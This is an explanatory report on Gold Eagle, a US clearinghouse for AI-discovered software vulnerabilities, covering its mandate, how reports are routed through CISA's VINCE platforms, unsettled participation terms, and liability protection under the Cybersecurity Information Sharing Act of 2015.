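# Gold Eagle: Terms of Participation and Legal Questions for AI Developers and Infrastructure Operators

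## What Gold Eagle is and who takes part

Gold Eagle is a United States government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program or system that an attacker could use. It collects flaws that people find with the help of AI, checks and ranks them, and coordinates their repair. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, and the White House announced its launch on 14 July. Companies join voluntarily. The groups with the most at stake are AI developers, software makers, maintainers of open-source code, independent security researchers, and operators of critical infrastructure such as banking, power, water, health care and communications.

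The clearinghouse builds on an older practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it later by arrangement. Publishing at once would give attackers a method before a patch (a change to the code that closes the flaw) exists. If the finder cannot reach the maker, or one flaw affects many products, a neutral coordinator can step in. The best-known American coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. After nearly three decades of this work, CERT/CC's staff concluded in its *CVD Guide* that many disputes about disclosure have no single right answer. The practice is still spreading. One day after the Gold Eagle launch, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure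 Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

### Why the government built it

Coordinated disclosure works only if people can keep up with the reports. AI models have become very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and defenders have rushed to find and patch the same flaws first. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, traces the clearinghouse to that rush. At a forum held on 30 July by the CVE Program (2026), which gives each publicly known vulnerability a standard number (a CVE ID), participants reported that higher volumes of reports add work at every stage, from initial sorting to validation, repair and the assignment of numbers. They also stressed that more vulnerabilities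 do not automatically mean more risk. The risk depends largely on whether an attacker can exploit a given flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

Attackers have also become faster. Hackers can now use AI to write an exploit, a working means of attack, within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The same article cites a March finding by the security firm Mandiant that patches came on average seven days after exploits.

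The other reason is that several teams with similar models may scan the same popular code and report the same flaws, while nobody looks at less prominent software. The government's answer is to "deconflict" scanning, which means keeping teams from duplicating each other's work. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described the goal as spreading the country's vulnerability hunters and their AI tools over the widest possible range of software.

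It is doubtful whether a voluntary body can do this. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that deconfliction "only works on the people inside the tent". Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they want. Moussouris thought it more realistic for government agencies to stop duplicating their own scans. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Participants in the CVE forum, however, still listed validation among the stages under pressure. Both may be right, since a security company with good models may find validation easier than a volunteer who maintains a library in their spare time.

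### What the order requires, and of whom

The clearinghouse's mandate is a single sentence in section 2(d) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse in "voluntary collaboration" with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is to coordinate and deconflict scanning, discover and validate vulnerabilities, and coordinate and prioritise both their repair and the distribution of patches. The deadline was 2 July, and the public launch came twelve days later. Nobody could have sued over the delay, because section 5 rules out any enforceable right against the government.

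Section 2(d) does not empower the government to make a company report, scan or patch anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a coordination mechanism rather than an instruction to fix flaws. The order also provides no new funding, and the White House (2026) stated in its launch release that the system uses the government's existing authorities and resources.

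The Treasury Department leads Gold Eagle. The Treasury Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy, and the secretaries of War and Homeland Security. The Department of War takes part through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes Gold Eagle as part of Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

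It is less clear how the agencies divide the daily work. SC Media noted that in mid-July the administration had not specified who would oversee it. CISA stated in a fact sheet of 14 August that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, but Treasury's share remained unclear. CISA does bring an existing disclosure programme with a statutory basis. In a filing quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves CISA CVD Program ICR* (2026), the agency relied on 6 U.S.C. 659(n), which covers coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It is harder to tell what the Department of War contributes. The department is linked to the work through the NSA, whose director also decides, under section 3 of the order, which AI models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities. Early government access to those models is a separate scheme.

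One reason for Treasury to lead is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. But its role has drawn criticism. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that vulnerability coordination depends on trust, and that Treasury has neither a coordination mission nor the relationships that CERT/CC and CISA have built with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of Corridor, saw no need for a new body and wanted the government to restaff CISA, which Congress had already made responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities. The criticism applies more to who sets priorities than to who handles reports, since the clearinghouse relies on CISA's disclosure programme.

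The National Cyber Director's role in Gold Eagle may also change. Sean Cairncross held the post at the launch. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganising its operational and policy structure for cyber after a leadership shake-up.

### The route of a report

Published accounts disagree about where a vulnerability report goes first. Cybersecurity Dive's report on the launch called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, the core of the programme, through which anyone could report a vulnerability to Gold Eagle. VINCE is a web platform that CERT/CC developed and CISA adopted in 2020 for coordinated disclosure. The law firm Steptoe more cautiously described Gold Eagle's role alongside the existing federal programmes as still developing.

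CISA describes Gold Eagle as a system that takes in AI-generated reports directly. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes the agency's Vulnerability Clearinghouse guidance, in which Gold Eagle "enables ingestion, validation, and deduplication of AI-enabled vulnerability reporting". The guidance continues, "For traditional vulnerability disclosure, continue to use VINCE." According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), CISA regards Gold Eagle as an additional reporting channel, and reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure open cases in VINCE. Gold Eagle therefore receives AI-generated reports in bulk and VINCE receives ordinary reports, but both channels can lead to the same kind of case.

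The Software Engineering Institute gave a different account. Paul Ruggiero, a senior editor there, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in reports at AI scale, analyse and prioritise them with automation and AI, and deliver them to CERT/CC. The two accounts are compatible if Gold Eagle is software that runs on top of VINCE, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes it as working within the platform. Where they conflict, CISA's account deserves more weight because CISA helps run the clearinghouse and owns the disclosure programme.

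Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a code library that water utilities use in their control systems, and the developer submits a report to Gold Eagle. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, used for the older reporting channel, shows what such a report needs to contain. The form has fields for the product and version, a technical description with a proof of concept if possible, the conditions an attacker would need, what the attacker would gain, and the tools the finder used. Reporters may use a pseudonym.

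The next step is to remove duplicates. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) describes how analysts in CISA's existing programme check whether a flaw already has a CVE ID and search old cases and publications. Bean leads the Idaho National Laboratory team that supports CISA in this work. Gold Eagle is meant to do such screening at scale, where several scanners may have reported the same flaw in different words. Validation then establishes that the flaw is real. The White House mentioned coordinating "scanning verifications" in its release but did not explain who verifies what.

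CISA recommends that organisations automate the ranking of flaws by urgency wherever possible, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". After the June order, the agency issued a Binding Operational Directive, which binds federal civilian agencies but not private companies. In it, CISA favoured ranking flaws by demonstrable risk and exploitability over treating them all alike. Gold Eagle may well use similar criteria, but the August descriptions contain no scoring rule.

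If the report meets the disclosure requirements, it becomes a case. An analyst connects the library's maintainer with the developer who reported the flaw and, according to Bean, helps them correspond. The maintainer writes the patch. Gold Eagle can supply information about urgency, and participating experts could help with the fix, but the people who own or maintain the code decide whether to repair it.

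The patch then has to reach the water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive found more support among experts for this function than for any other. Operators often do not know how a flaw in a component affects them, and a bespoke industrial system may not accept a patch, in which case the operator has to reduce the risk another way. The government has some knowledge of which industries foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting, and could use it to tell operators what to do first. The last step is to publish an advisory that describes the flaw, usually with a CVE ID, so that everyone else who uses the library can act.

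On 17 September, CISA launched a new platform for this process, VINCE-NT (short for "New Technology"), which it hosts and manages itself. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reported that the agency would transfer active cases within weeks and leave historical data on the old system. CISA says it has improved functions including triage, secure file sharing and the publication of advisories, and Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, also reports better integration with the agency's internal tools. CERT/CC keeps the original VINCE for its own work, but according to its reporting page, every report to CISA in the ordinary disclosure programme has had to go through VINCE-NT since 17 November. Anyone who follows the August advice to "continue to use VINCE" and expects CISA to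 act should now use the new platform.

Neither French nor Poireault mentions Gold Eagle. CISA presumably now opens Gold Eagle cases in VINCE-NT, but the published accounts do not confirm this. They also leave unclear what happens to a report that fails the disclosure requirements, and whether CERT/CC's analysts still receive the prioritised reports that Ruggiero described. In August Moussouris warned that CERT/CC lacked the funds for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or even months. If the casework has moved to CISA, then CISA must find enough analysts, and Stamos thinks that agency itself needs restaffing.

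### The participants

The White House named no companies at the launch. It credited "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies with building the system, and the order adds the AI industry. AI developers matter because their models produce many of the findings and because they can also scan on others' behalf. SC Media said it expected Anthropic to take part.

Software makers and open-source maintainers receive the findings. Large vendors have paid security teams, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers who already struggle with the surge of AI-discovered bugs. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Infosecurity Magazine therefore expected maintainers to be heavily involved. Moussouris, otherwise a critic, saw value in a clearinghouse that validates findings before they reach maintainers and sends fixes to everyone affected.

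Infrastructure operators can report flaws they find in their own systems, but most will probably join for the warnings and patches. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told GovCIO Media & Research that sharing could especially help smaller operators such as municipalities, because they may lack the resources to find and handle vulnerabilities alone. Section 2(c) of the order, on access to security tools, mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities for the same reason.

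Independent researchers do not appear in section 2(d), although they have long been a main source of vulnerability reports. They can still report to CISA, but Lorenc doubted that anyone would go to the clearinghouse first. Most people will start with the vendor or maintainer and turn to the government when a flaw needs national coordination.

Industry has set up its own coordination projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements such efforts rather than replaces them. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the need for a separate clearinghouse was unclear when the government could have put more resources into existing structures. Lorenc expected the hubs to settle on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

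Companies can therefore choose where to report a finding, so Gold Eagle has to attract them. Shane Barney, a former security chief at U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that the government had said little about the protections companies would receive for reporting voluntarily. He thought this could make companies hesitate to report, particularly when a vulnerability has no fix yet.

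## The terms of joining that were still undecided

A company that wanted such protections in writing would look for them in a participation agreement, which sets out who may take part in a scheme, what each side must do and how a member leaves. Gold Eagle launched without a published agreement. On 29 July, two weeks after the launch, Mayer Brown listed six matters that the White House had left open: who participates, which software the programme tests, how long findings stay inside it, what participants commit to, how it handles the practical difficulties of patching, and how it affects other federal initiatives. An agreement would also have to name who runs the clearinghouse day to day and explain how a member can leave, neither of which is on Mayer Brown's list.

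| Term | Summer 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join | No published criteria; an email route for water utilities | No published criteria |
| Who has joined | The White House named no companies | No public list |
| What gets scanned | Heavy focus on open-source code; no stated method of choosing | No stated method |
| Who receives findings | Distribution system still under construction | Broad groups of recipients known; no rules on access or timing |
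| Duty to write or install patches | None in the order; no programme terms | No programme terms |
| Daily management | Treasury in the lead; operator unspecified | CISA helps to run it; division of work unpublished |
| Leaving | Nothing published | Nothing published |
| Fit with other programmes | Unclear | Supplements existing disclosure channels; does not take incident reports |

Other law firms listed similar open questions. Ballard Spahr wrote on its blog, Consumer Finance Monitor, that it was unclear how companies would join, which information-sharing protocols would apply, how the government would protect sensitive findings, and how Gold Eagle would fit in with existing federal programmes and information-sharing organisations. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted the lack of guidance on how to engage, on confidentiality and on how the government would set priorities. Charfoos,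 Reed and colleagues (2026), in *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*, advised Paul Hastings clients to work out, before taking part, which contractual and confidentiality safeguards they needed. Covington recommended on its blog, Inside Privacy, that readers monitor the programme.

The fact that these lawyers agree is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all reading the same short press release and one-sentence mandate. The points that only one of them noticed are often more useful.

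### Who may join, and who already has

McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, another law-firm note, described the system as "not currently available for public use". The firm could not tell whether Gold Eagle would serve every organisation, as CISA's public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities does, or only government and critical infrastructure. This seems to contradict Cybersecurity Dive's launch coverage, which reported that anyone could submit a vulnerability. Steptoe added that submitters could stay anonymous, or leave contact details if they wanted to join the discussion with vendors and researchers.

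Both accounts can be true if reporting a flaw is different from joining. Someone who reports a flaw may get a say in how that one case is handled. A participant presumably gets more, such as prioritised findings about other people's software and some part in planning the scans. The government has not published how the two roles differ.

The only concrete route for joining came from WaterISAC, which circulates security information among water and wastewater utilities, rather than from the law firms. WaterISAC announced on 16 July that it was involved in Gold Eagle. Members could apply to participate directly by writing to a federal email address, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). The word "apply" suggests that applicants can be refused, but the notice gives no criteria or timetable for a decision. It is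 also unclear whether a hospital or a software company could use the same address.

The government publishes eligibility rules for comparable services. For its Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program, CISA (2025) listed the target sectors (energy, water and wastewater, communications, health care and transport) and said it assessed eligibility separately for each service, giving priority to high-risk organisations. A similar short statement for Gold Eagle would answer McDonald Hopkins' question.

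The existing participants are also largely unknown. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the launch that the administration did not identify even the AI companies contributing resources. Anthropic had said that it would take part, and SC Media reported that the company had also committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat-intelligence reports. Anthropic and WaterISAC are the two organisations whose involvement is public, and both disclosed it themselves.

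The government may have a good reason not to name the participants, since attackers could use a list to learn which organisations hold details of unpatched flaws. But a software maker has an equally good reason to ask who will see the flaws in its products, particularly if competitors will. The government could show applicants the list in confidence, though it has not said whether it does.

### Which software, and who chooses

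Mayer Brown asked how the programme would select software for testing. Officials hinted at an answer in July. The National Cyber Director called open-source developers "important partners", and Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme would concentrate on open-source code because much infrastructure depends on it and few people examine it. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cited the 2021 flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool. Commercial products often contain open-source code that nobody has documented, so CISA and industry spent months finding and fixing the affected software.

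K&L Gates inferred a different priority from the Treasury Secretary's remarks and expected Gold Eagle to approach banks among the first companies. The two priorities overlap because banks also use open-source code, but they differ for a library that runs mainly in water pumps or hospital equipment. Without a published selection method, an operator outside finance cannot tell whether anyone will scan the software it depends on.

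An agreement would also have to distinguish between scanning code and scanning live systems. Anyone may examine open-source code, but scanning proprietary source code normally requires the maker's cooperation. Scanning a utility's working network requires the utility's permission and care not to disturb old equipment. The order refers only to software vulnerabilities, but CyberScoop described the planned search as covering systems as well as software. K&L Gates advised clients to list the business units, systems and data that scanning might involve, which is a sensible precaution until the government defines the scope.

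It was also unclear who would operate the models. A senior White House official told reporters that closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, would help find vulnerabilities. That could mean that the developer, government staff using an account, or another participant would run the scans. The choice affects who pays for the computing and who sees the results first. Mayer Brown raised part of this question when it asked which developers would make models available.

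The plan to prevent duplicate scanning needs its own rules. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris described less AI computing wasted on the same targets as a realistic benefit. To achieve that, participants would have to tell someone what they intended to scan and sometimes leave a target to another team. No published document explains whether such an allocation would be binding. A strict one could cause flaws to be missed, since two models may find different flaws in the same code.

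### Who receives the findings, and when

A senior official told reporters on a press call covered by The Record that Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities when it launched, but that its administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. Charfoos and colleagues advised companies to confirm their contacts at CISA so that they would receive alerts "if and when" wider distribution began.

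Mayer Brown asked which infrastructure operators would have access, whether every finding would be passed downstream in the same way, how long findings would stay among participants, and how much detail would eventually become public. It also asked whether a software company could tell customers outside the programme about a flaw in its own product. None of the other firms raised that last point, and it may be the hardest to settle. Suppose a software maker has a thousand customers, of whom fifty belong to Gold Eagle. If it may warn only those fifty, the rest stay exposed without knowing it, but if it may warn all of them, the finding is no longer confidential in practice.

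Charfoos and colleagues considered the reverse problem, in which a company's existing promises to customers or suppliers not to disclose certain information could prevent it from sharing a finding with Gold Eagle at all. A workable agreement would need to cover both problems and the length of any embargo.

WaterISAC, an information-sharing organisation, told its members that it would pass on relevant information as it became available, but how freely it can do so depends on the access rules. If only direct participants may see a finding before publication, a utility that relies on WaterISAC will hear of it later than one that joined. If information-sharing organisations may forward findings at once, most small operators have little reason to join directly.

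### What participants would promise

The order imposes no duty to patch, but a participant could accept one by contract. Mayer Brown therefore asked what commitments, if any, software developers would make to write patches and infrastructure owners would make to install them. K&L Gates asked more generally whether voluntary participation would carry any obligations.

Software makers would find it hard to keep a promise to fix every validated flaw by a fixed date. Moussouris pointed to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which showed that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reported bugs. The figure covers one company's reports, and some of the unpatched bugs may have been recent. Even so, repair was clearly far behind discovery, and Gold Eagle is meant to increase discovery further. A maker could more safely promise to acknowledge a report, investigate it and give a reason for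 any delay.

Operators face different obstacles. Mayer Brown mentioned the difficulty of delivering patches to equipment in the field, the complex mix of third-party components, and system owners' limited resources. An operator often cannot install a patch until its supplier has adapted and tested it, so a deadline that starts with Gold Eagle's alert could pass before the patch is ready.

Moussouris also doubted that one central ranking could suit everyone. In her reading, two and possibly three of the four criteria in CISA's directive on prioritising security updates depend on the organisation. A hospital, a bank and a federal agency may be right to patch the same flaws in different orders. K&L Gates noted that CISA and CERT/CC already share a method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, for ranking urgency without a numerical score. An agreement could refer to that method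 and let the operator make the final decision, but the government has not said that it will.

Some commitments would involve supplying staff. The official on the press call described a joint team of industry and government engineers working to triage, prioritise and fix vulnerabilities. Published accounts do not specify which companies supply the engineers, who pays them, or who is responsible if their patch breaks a customer's system. The order brought no new funding, so a company that offers staff would probably have to pay for them itself.

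Joining would also create work inside a company. Steptoe advised each organisation to decide who may report to Gold Eagle, who answers its alerts, and who approves repairs and disclosures. It also suggested changing supplier contracts to require coordination among all affected parties when a company reports a flaw. Those contracts could extend a participant's commitments to suppliers that never joined.

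None of these firms asked about a deadline on the government's side, for example for validating a report, which is surprising given Moussouris's warning that reports could wait for weeks or months. Moussouris wanted the government to record repair rates, patching times and the recurrence of bugs from the start, so that people could later judge whether the programme had helped. The government could also promise to share those figures with participants, which would take little effort and would help them decide whether to stay.

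### Who runs it, and who signs

Treasury leads Gold Eagle, but another agency could operate it. A week after the launch, Charfoos and colleagues were still telling companies to watch for "any agency designated to administer the program". Participants need to know which body they are contracting with, because the one that signs must have the power to bind the others. They also need to know who can change the terms and who hears complaints.

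Only K&L Gates examined the position of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which built the reporting platform. The institute is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), an independent body that works for a sponsoring agency. Special rules require it to act objectively and in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest, and generally refrain from competing with private companies. K&L Gates regarded the choice of an FFRDC as deliberate, because companies can give it sensitive information without disclosing it to a competitor.

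The institute's sponsor is the Department of War, but Treasury leads Gold Eagle. An FFRDC may work for an agency other than its sponsor only under limited authorities, and only where the private sector cannot supply the work. K&L Gates therefore thought that the legal route Treasury uses to assign the institute work could affect how the programme operates. That second condition may become harder to meet as industry clearinghouses grow, at least for services they also offer. An FFRDC also has unusually wide access to government and supplier data, and must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. A participant would want the agreement to state whether Carnegie Mellon is a party and what its staff may see.

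This problem may be smaller since CISA moved to VINCE-NT in September. If Gold Eagle's cases moved there too, the institute probably handles less of the participants' information than K&L Gates assumed.

### How a participant leaves

None of the law firms discussed how a company would leave the programme. A company that joined voluntarily can stop taking part, but it would still hold what it had learned, and the government would still hold what it had submitted. The agreement would have to specify whether confidentiality continues, whether the company can withdraw findings that have not yet become cases, and who takes over the scanning it had agreed to do. An AI developer would also need to end any access to its models that it had granted for the programme.

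Companies had reason to want an exit because the 2015 Act, the main source of legal protection for sharing this kind of information, was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A company that joined in August could not know whether the same protection would cover a report it made in October. A clause allowing it to suspend participation if the Act lapsed would have dealt with that risk.

### What CISA's August guidance settled

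CISA's fact sheet of 14 August gave the clearest official description of Gold Eagle, but it mostly explained how the system processes reports. In the passage that Cybersecurity Dive quoted, the agency called Gold Eagle "a software capability". The White House had presented it a month earlier as a new operational model for cyber defence. The narrower description may explain why membership terms are missing, since people can submit reports to software without joining it. It does not explain how companies would take part in the coordinated scanning and joint repair that the order also requires.

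The guidance did answer part of Mayer Brown's question about other federal initiatives by leaving the ordinary disclosure channel in place. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* adds that companies should keep reporting active cyber incidents through existing incident channels. A company therefore does not need to replace its current procedures to use Gold Eagle.

K&L Gates had raised a concern about companies that run their own disclosure programmes or pay outsiders to find bugs. Such a company could receive reports of the same flaw both directly and through Gold Eagle, with different publication dates. CISA's assurance that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts leaves open which date prevails.

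The closest thing to an admission rule is the disclosure test that Jamison reported, but it applies to reports and does not settle who may participate. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names software vendors, system operators, federal agencies and critical infrastructure as the recipients of validated findings. It does not mention an order of priority among them or a time limit for access.

The same alert, which Wiley Rein published on 3 September, is the latest detailed legal analysis of Gold Eagle. The firm advised organisations to examine the terms and legal obligations that apply to participation, but did not identify any. It suggested that if the 2015 Act expired or did not fully cover a company's activities, protection "could be through contractual terms governing participation" or through other government policies. The conditional wording suggests that Wiley Rein's lawyers had not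 seen such terms either.

As of early December 2026, no participation agreement, terms of use or list of participants appears to have been published. Private agreements may well exist, since WaterISAC was already taking part in July and the government may send documents to those who apply by email. But outsiders cannot compare such documents or check whether a large AI company received better terms than a small utility.

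### What this means for a developer and a utility

An AI developer whose model has found several hundred flaws in open-source libraries, for example, can report some of them without agreeing to anything further, once it has checked its contracts and the legal protection available. The developer would learn how quickly the clearinghouse responds and whether maintainers receive usable findings. It would still have to decide whether to contact maintainers first, as most finders do.

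Offering the model itself is a much larger step than offering reports. The developer would need to know who chooses the targets, who pays for the computing, who sees the raw results and whether it may continue its own scans. It may also have made commitments to other groups. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the industry programmes Akrites and Athena involve frontier AI companies and members of two company-led coalitions, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A developer in one of these groups could owe the same finding to two coordinators with different rules. A developer could reasonably begin with reports and hold back the model until a named agency has answered these questions in writing.

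A small water utility has less to offer and less bargaining power. It mainly wants to learn which flaws affect its pumps and control systems and what to do about them. It can get some of this information through WaterISAC without joining Gold Eagle. Direct participation might bring earlier or more detailed warnings, but no published rule guarantees either. Participation might also require a staff member who can receive sensitive alerts and act on them at any hour, which may not be possible for a utility with one IT employee.

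The utility could still inquire by email, since asking commits it to nothing. It should ask whether direct participants receive anything that WaterISAC cannot forward, whether anyone will scan its live network, and whether an alert creates a duty to act within a set time. If its control system cannot accept a patch, it should also ask whether isolating the equipment or limiting access to it would be an adequate response. Unless the answers show a clear advantage, the utility is probably better off receiving warnings through WaterISAC and using its limited staff time to act on them.

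## Protection from lawsuits under the 2015 information-sharing law

Until the government publishes terms for Gold Eagle, a company that reports a flaw has to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) for protection from lawsuits. Congress passed the Act so that companies could warn each other and the government about cyber threats with less legal risk. At the July launch, a senior White House official told reporters that the Act had made Gold Eagle possible. The Record reported that the official also warned the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" unless Congress renewed the Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the clearinghouse relies on the Act's liability protections to exchange information.

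The Act permits a company to monitor systems, operate defences and share information "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (6 U.S.C. § 1503), so other statutes cannot make those acts illegal. It also bars lawsuits over some of the same activities (§ 1505), and a court must dismiss such a suit promptly, which spares the company most of the cost of defending itself. The Act exempts some cooperation between competitors from antitrust law and limits how the government may release and use the information it receives.

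### Which information the Act covers

The Act's protection for sharing covers only cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A company may still be free to share other material, but without that protection.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of these things:

- malicious reconnaissance, such as probing a system for weaknesses
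- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
- a security vulnerability
- a method of tricking a legitimate user into letting an attacker in
- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the actual or potential harm from an incident
- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A combination of these also counts. A security vulnerability is "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. Security controls are the safeguards that protect a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

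A flaw that an AI model finds fits this definition, which doesn't depend on who or what found the flaw or whether an attacker has ever used it. *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), which the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice wrote for companies, gives the example of a software publisher that shares a vulnerability in its own product. The guidance does not have the force of law, but it shows how the two departments read the Act.

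Protection is less certain for false findings. If a model reports a flaw that does not exist, the report describes no attribute of the software, and a vendor that lost sales could argue that the sender had not shared an indicator. The definition of an indicator also covers anomalous activity that "appears to indicate" a vulnerability, but a model's misreading of source code hardly fits that description. A developer that sends thousands of machine-generated reports therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to validate them first.

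Exploit code is a method of exploiting a vulnerability, so it can also be an indicator, within the limit set by the word "necessary". A short proof of concept that shows a maintainer how the flaw works probably qualifies. Sharing a finished attack tool that also steals passwords and hides its traces is harder to justify, because the maintainer could fix the flaw without it. The guidance allows a manufacturer to share unexecuted malware from its own network, so dangerous code is not automatically outside the definition. But that malware is itself the threat that others need to recognise, while an exploit written by a developer's own model only shows what an attacker might do.

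A patch that a utility chooses to install qualifies as a defensive measure, which the law defines as "an action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that is applied to a system and detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or vulnerability. The definition excludes anything that destroys, disables, substantially harms or gives unauthorised access to another party's system without consent. A fix that a developer installs on someone else's system without permission may therefore not qualify, even if the developer means well.

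Gold Eagle also needs information that probably fits neither category, such as the scanning plans that participants share to avoid duplicate work. A plan doesn't describe a vulnerability or mitigate anything, and neither does a message that a scan found no problems. The immunity therefore seems to cover only part of one of the clearinghouse's main functions. The practical risk is small for plans to scan public code, because few people could claim that such a plan had harmed them, but it is greater for plans that reveal something about a customer's private systems.

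Some commentators want Congress to update the Act's definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI and that its definitions do not explicitly capture operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. But the Act already covers more of operators' equipment than this suggests. Its definition of an information system names industrial control systems and programmable logic controllers, so a flaw in a water utility's pump controller is covered.

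In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said one could argue that the law's existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He still wanted Congress to add terms for problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Those terms would matter to AI developers who want to report attacks on their models, but less to Gold Eagle, which mostly handles ordinary software flaws found in a new way.

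### The conditions for immunity

Section 1505 protects a "private entity" from lawsuits. Section 1501 of the U.S. Code defines the term to include individuals, companies and non-profit organisations, along with their employees and agents. It also includes a state or local government when it provides utility services such as water or power. An independent researcher, a volunteer maintainer and a municipal water utility can therefore all claim the immunity. Other state and local bodies may share information under the Act, but section 1505 does not protect them.

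The sender must have a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its information from a threat or vulnerability. Reporting a flaw so that somebody can fix it meets this test easily. An AI developer may also want to advertise its model or embarrass a rival, but the law's wording favours the developer when motives are mixed. Congress required the government to use shared information "solely" for listed purposes, but left that word out of the condition for companies. A report that served no protective purpose would still fail the test.

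Before sharing an indicator, the sender must also remove any information that it knows to be personal information about a specific individual and that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat. It can review each report or use a technical tool, though a developer with thousands of findings will realistically need the tool. Most reports about source code contain little personal information, but a proof of concept may include real customer records, and a screenshot may show an employee's messages. The duty depends on what the sender knows at the time, so the sender should not lose immunity over an honest oversight.

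According to DHS and DOJ, each transmission must meet the conditions separately. If a developer sends a report to WaterISAC and WaterISAC passes it to a utility, both senders must meet them. Everyone who provides or receives an indicator must also protect it with a security control, and a recipient must obey any lawful restrictions the sender placed on its use.

The last condition applies only when a company shares with the federal government. The company must then use a channel consistent with section 1504 of the U.S. Code, under which the government receives indicators sent by email, web form or automated feed through a process within the Department of Homeland Security. A developer that writes directly to a library's maintainer does not have to meet this condition, but if it emails the same report to the Treasury Department, it may lose the immunity, even though Treasury leads Gold Eagle.

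The automated feed is the best-known part of the Homeland Security process. Squire Patton Boggs (2016) advised clients that sharing through it earns liability protection if the company meets the Act's other requirements. But the feed is a poor fit for most Gold Eagle reports. The programme's definition of an indicator, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, refers to signs that an attack is imminent or under way or that a compromise may have occurred. A flaw that nobody has yet exploited gives none of these signs. A web form or email address within the department is a more natural route for reporting such a flaw.

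The Homeland Security channel must automatically pass the indicators it receives to a group of federal bodies that includes Treasury, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War) and the Justice Department. Once a company has shared an indicator, section 1504 also lets the company communicate directly with a federal agency to describe the threat or develop a defensive measure. For example, a developer could report a flaw through Homeland Security and then work on the patch with engineers at Treasury.

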